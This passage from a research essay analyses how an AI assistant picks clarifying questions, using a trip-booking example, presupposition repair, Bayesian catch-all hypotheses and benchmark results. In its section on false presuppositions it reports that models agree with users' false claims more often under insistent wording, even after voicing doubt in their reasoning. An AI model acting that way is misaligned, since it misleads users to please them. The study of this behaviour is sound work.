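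1. State the decision as a question, such as "Which booking would be best for this user?", and list the actions and preference states.
2. Write some candidate questions.
3. List what each candidate presupposes and estimate how likely that is to be true.
4. Repair any candidate with a doubtful presupposition, either by adding an answer or by asking about the presupposition first.
5. Drop candidates whose answers the assistant already knows.
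6. Work out which preference states each answer would rule out.
7. Estimate the value of each candidate, including any follow-up questions, and subtract the cost. Ask the best one if the result is positive. Otherwise, act.
8. Classify the reply as a direct answer, a partial answer, a corrective answer or no answer, and only then update the probabilities. Go back to step 1 after a corrective answer and to step 2 after any other reply.

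Step 6 specifies how the assistant should interpret each answer, but it doesn't eliminate any questions, because a question can be worth asking even if its answer rules out no preference state.

### Running the trip through it

Suppose the assistant considers the usual four preference states (price, speed, low carbon and nothing in particular) and writes four candidate questions. A yes-no question reduces the user's utility by 1 unit, and a question with a list of options reduces it by 1.2.

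- **"Which city are you going to?"** The request already named the city, so step 5 removes this question.
- **"Did you enjoy the bus last time?"** This presupposes that the user took the bus, which has a probability of only 0.47. The assistant could ask about that first, but "Did you take the bus last time?" is worth 0.9 and costs 1.
- **"Is price your priority?"** This always has a true answer. Followed by a question about speed when the answer is "no", it is worth 3.2 and costs 1.6 on average, which leaves 1.6.
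- **"Is your priority price, speed or carbon?"** One user in ten has no priority, so this question needs a repair.

The table compares two ways of repairing the question with leaving it unchanged. As before, users with no priority are assumed to answer "price" if the list has no option for them.

| Version | Expected utility of the booking | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 9.0 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
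| Three options and "nothing in particular" | 9.5 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| "Do you have a priority?", then three options | 9.5 | 2.1 | 7.4 |

Adding an answer is the better repair here, and asking about the presupposition first is worse than leaving the question unchanged. Asking first makes more sense when the presupposition is probably false or the question that depends on it is long. For example, an assistant that wants ten ratings of someone's last bus trip should first ask whether they have ever taken a bus.

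Asking the repaired question leaves a value of 8.3, which is 2.0 more than booking the train without asking, so the assistant asks it. When a reply comes, the assistant has to decide what kind of reply it is.

| Reply | Type | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| "Speed" | Direct | Books the plane |
| "Well, I'm not in a hurry" | Partial | Rules out speed, then asks whether price is the priority, which is now worth 1.9 |
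| "I'm not going any more, the meeting's online" | Corrective | Leaves the four probabilities alone and goes back to step 1, where there is no longer a trip to book |
| "Just sort it out, please" | None | Raises its estimate of what another question would cost, and books the train |

Another user might say, "I've hurt my back and can't sit for long." This reply is also corrective, because it denies that the user's priority is one of the four possibilities. Suppose the short flight has a utility of 8 for this user, the train 2 and the bus 0. An assistant that had to fit the reply into its list might choose "nothing in particular" and book the train, and the user would lose 6 units of utility. If one user in twenty were in a similar position, the average loss would be 0.3. That is much less than the 3.2 the assistant gains by asking about priorities, but it falls entirely on a few people.

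### Systems that do some of the steps

The Talkamatic Dialogue Manager is a commercial platform for conversational programs that handles parts of steps 4 and 8. *Towards Negotiative Dialogue for the Talkamatic Dialogue Manager* (Larsson, Berman and Hjelm, 2024) describes a text chat in which one person looked up phone numbers for another. The person searching often asked "Do you know which street it is?" instead of "Which street is it?" The direct question presupposes that the other person knows the street. The indirect one lets them say "no" if they don't, and if they do, they will usually just name the street, so this repair doesn't require an extra question.

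Larsson and colleagues added such questions to a development version of the platform. In one of their examples, the program has found 4,345 people called Anna Andersson and asks "Do you know the city?" The reply "Gothenburg" reduces them to 86. The program can also use an answer to a question it didn't ask, such as the person's age when it asked for the street. But a developer has to mark in advance which questions take the "Do you know" form, and the paper doesn't describe any way to calculate which question is worth asking.

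Step 5 requires a record of what the user has settled. GoDIS, a system Larsson described in 2002, keeps a shared list of accepted statements and a stack of open questions, according to *Étude cognitive des processus de construction d'une requête* (2014).

An assistant also needs a way to add preferences missing from its initial list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games so that the list of possible goals can change during a conversation. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and then add "no dairy". After each round of dialogue, a language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, this method matched users' intentions better than methods that didn't track goals explicitly.

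REVOIR already carries out most of step 7. However, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that users will answer any question the assistant asks. In their model, users can correct the assistant's actions but can't object to its questions.

### Would a good Bayesian need the checks?

A strong objection to the whole procedure is that an assistant wouldn't need its logical checks if it had a probability for every preference a user could have and for every reply each user could give. It wouldn't need step 5, because a question whose answer is already certain has a value of 0. It wouldn't need a rule about missing answers, because the value calculation already gives the longer list a higher value. It would treat a corrective answer as a reply that is more likely from some users than from others.

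We can make the objection more precise. Let $C$ be the set of all candidate questions and $F$ the ones that pass the logical checks. Every question in $F$ is also in $C$, so

$$\max_{Q \in F} \left[ VOI(Q) - c(Q) \right] \leq \max_{Q \in C} \left[ VOI(Q) - c(Q) \right]$$

Removing questions can never help this assistant, and removing the best one does harm. Repairing questions also doesn't help if the repaired versions were already among the candidates.

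The objection is right about this ideal assistant, but real assistants consider fewer possibilities. When a question's presupposition is false, the truth is often something the assistant never considered, such as the injured back. Bayes' rule alone can't handle this, because it only redistributes probability among the possibilities the assistant already considers.

Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a patient who thinks they have disease A, B or C. The doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants and that the patient doesn't have the second. The patient had never divided C into variants, so they had assigned no probability to what they just learned. Piermont argues that although Bayes' rule doesn't apply here, the reasoning behind it still limits which new beliefs are reasonable. Bayes' rule covers learning that a proposition you had already considered is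 true. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether it can be extended to propositions you had never thought of.

A Bayesian can respond by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". Many philosophers regard such hypotheses as defective, but *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends the orthodox theory and argues that it is particularly well suited to newly discovered possibilities.

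In the trip example, suppose the assistant gives "something else" a probability of 0.05 and scales the other four down to make room. If the user says "none of those" to price, speed and carbon, the probability of "something else" rises to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.095} \approx 0.34$$

where 0.095 is the new probability of "nothing in particular". The assistant now has a good reason to ask what else matters. But it still can't calculate which booking is best, because "something else" doesn't determine how good the plane would be.

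*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that she is overlooking something but not what it is. She has a single estimate of the value of learning something unforeseeable, and a probability that each action will surprise her. An assistant could compare an open question with a row of buttons in the same way, since an open question is much more likely to produce a surprise. In this model, the prospect of a surprise affects the choice only when the known possibilities offer a low payoff. So the assistant should ask an open question when none of the bookings it could make looks good for the user, and doesn't need to when the train looks fine.

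An incomplete list can also lead the assistant to ask the wrong questions. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that active learning uses its model twice, once to choose the data and once to learn from it, so a wrong model can do damage both times. They divide the resulting error into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar{f}$ the best approximation the model allows, and $\hat{f}$ what the program has learned. In any one situation,

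$$(\hat{f} - f^*)^2 = (\bar{f} - f^*)^2 + (\hat{f} - \bar{f})^2 + 2(\bar{f} - f^*)(\hat{f} - \bar{f})$$

The first term is the error that remains even if the program learns as well as its model allows, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second comes from having limited data. The third is negative when the other two errors point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The researchers' rule for choosing data accounts for this cancellation, and it beat rules that considered only how informative the data was. Bayesian methods can therefore limit the damage from a wrong model, but an assistant whose model leaves out comfort will still misjudge users who care about it.

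Actively choosing questions can still help when the program's model of the person is wrong. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people who decided by if-then rules, while the program assumed they added up weighted features. When there were many features, choosing comparisons actively was still marginally more accurate after 30 comparisons than choosing them at random.

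The logic has a similar weakness, because it also needs a list. Suppose the assistant's premise is that every user cares most about price, speed or carbon, or has no priority. A question with those four answers passes the check for soundness, even if the user cares most about protecting an injured back. The check can't detect that the premise is false or identify the missing priority.

But the logic does provide a way to reject the whole list. The assistant can write down "the user's situation is none of these four" without knowing what the fifth might be, and can offer that as a reply. This is the same proposition as the Bayesian's catch-all, so both approaches recommend the same extra option. The objection is therefore right in principle, but in practice the checks can improve the lists of hypotheses and replies with little effort before the calculation begins, provided that the assistant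 can carry them out accurately.

### Can language models find what is missing?

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can identify the one missing fact needed to solve a problem. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to work out how many she has now. The right question is how many she had to begin with. Any answer to it settles the problem, so the question meets Wiśniewski's strictest standard, regular erotetic implication.

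The best models chose the right question for over 90% of school math problems. They did much worse on puzzles about which rules apply to an imaginary person, where the best score was 50%, and on planning how to stack blocks, where it was 47%. A model could solve the complete problem and still choose the wrong question. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one complete version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, but it chose the right question for only 37% of them. The puzzles had true-or-false answers, so some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses.

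An ordinary search program that worked backward from the goal for up to ten steps found the right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles. An assistant whose knowledge is already in the form of explicit rules should therefore leave this check to a conventional program.

*QuestBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on problems with up to four missing facts. The models hardly ever mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how many facts were missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. No model identified the exact set of missing facts in more than 40% of the problems with two missing or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only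 a little.

In the logic problems, models that asked about an irrelevant fact first and a relevant one second did almost as well as those that started with a relevant one. The order mattered more in medical problems, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. There, models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, even when they eventually got all the information. An assistant that orders its questions sensibly at step 7 may therefore interpret the answers better too.

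Models also handle some kinds of missing information better than others. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) damaged problems in six ways and scored whether models asked for information, gave a conditional answer or declined to answer. Several models did fairly well when a number was missing, but no model did well on all six.

### Can they detect false presuppositions?

Research on false presuppositions in language models mostly concerns questions that users ask. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 questions in German about things politicians hadn't done. One was whether the audience had failed to applaud after a Social Democrat gave a speech at the rival Christian Democrats' conference. GPT-4o rejected the false presuppositions 84% of the time and Mistral-7B only 2%.

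A model might accept a false presupposition because it lacks the relevant facts or because it doesn't challenge the user. To separate these explanations, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked models about political parties' positions both directly and through loaded questions. For example, they asked whether a party supported border controls and whether voters resented the party's opposition to such controls. They conclude that models have significant trouble rejecting users' false beliefs.

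*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning before answering improved overall accuracy by 2–11%, but the models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. They agreed more often when the user's wording was more insistent. In 57% of 240 examined responses that supported a false claim, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. An assistant therefore needs a rule that triggers a repair when its reasoning expresses uncertainty about a presupposition.

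Doubting too much is also a problem. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods better at catching false presuppositions tended to be worse at answering ordinary questions, because their fact-checking was weak. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without external sources correctly rejected 93% of false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of true ones.

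Wang and colleagues also labeled 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found that about 13% had a false presupposition. If 13% of presuppositions were false and a model checked them as Gemini checked the ones about cancer, the share of its objections that were justified would be

$$\frac{0.13 \times 0.93}{0.13 \times 0.93 + 0.87 \times 0.67} \approx 0.17$$

About five out of six objections would be mistaken. When the team weighted the results by the 13% rate, simply answering the question was the best method overall.

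None of these studies tested whether a model can check its own questions about what a user wants. That might be easier because the assistant wrote the question and may have a record of its assumptions, or harder because no reference work states whether a particular user has a travel priority. If the assistant's checks are unreliable, it should add an answer option or ask "Do you know...?" instead of asking a separate question about every presupposition it doubts, since an unnecessary question takes up a whole turn and an unnecessary option takes only a moment to read.

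### An experiment to measure the gain

To find out whether the logical checks help, researchers could give four assistants the same language model, candidate questions and value calculation:

| | Replies go straight into the update | Assistant classifies replies first |
|---|---|---|
| **No checks before asking** | Value calculation only | Classification only |
| **Checks and repairs before asking** | Checks only | Full procedure |

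This design would separate the benefit of asking better questions from that of interpreting replies better. REVOIR would be a natural choice for the assistant that uses only the value calculation, although the researchers would have to let its simulated users object to questions or decline to answer. The assistants without the extra steps should use the same amount of computation to review their questions in a general way. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra reasoning rather than the logic.

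A fifth assistant would test the redundancy objection. It would have a catch-all hypothesis but no logical checks, and it could add new preferences during the conversation, as Ma and colleagues' method does. If it did as well as the full procedure, the explicit checks would be unnecessary.

The researchers should also vary the share of users whose preference isn't on the assistant's initial list, for example from 0% to 30%. If the checks work by exposing gaps in the list, their benefit should grow with this share. At 0%, the checks might make the assistant slightly worse by adding pointless options and questions. The researchers should report results separately for users whose preferences are on the list, because an average over a sample with many unusual users would hide any such harm.

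The main measure should be utility minus a penalty for the questions. But an assistant can book the right trip by luck. Huang and colleagues note that on one medical benchmark, a model answered 60–70% of cases correctly before asking anything. They therefore also measure "final sufficiency", which is whether the information a model has gathered is enough to determine the correct answer, regardless of the answer it gives. For the trip, this would mean checking whether the user's replies were enough to identify the best booking.

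Researchers could vary how often simulated users go along with false presuppositions to see how much this affects the results. Measuring how often people actually do so requires real participants. They should be planning their own trips, because someone playing a role can consult the description they were given, while a person with no travel priority may not notice that a question assumes they have one.
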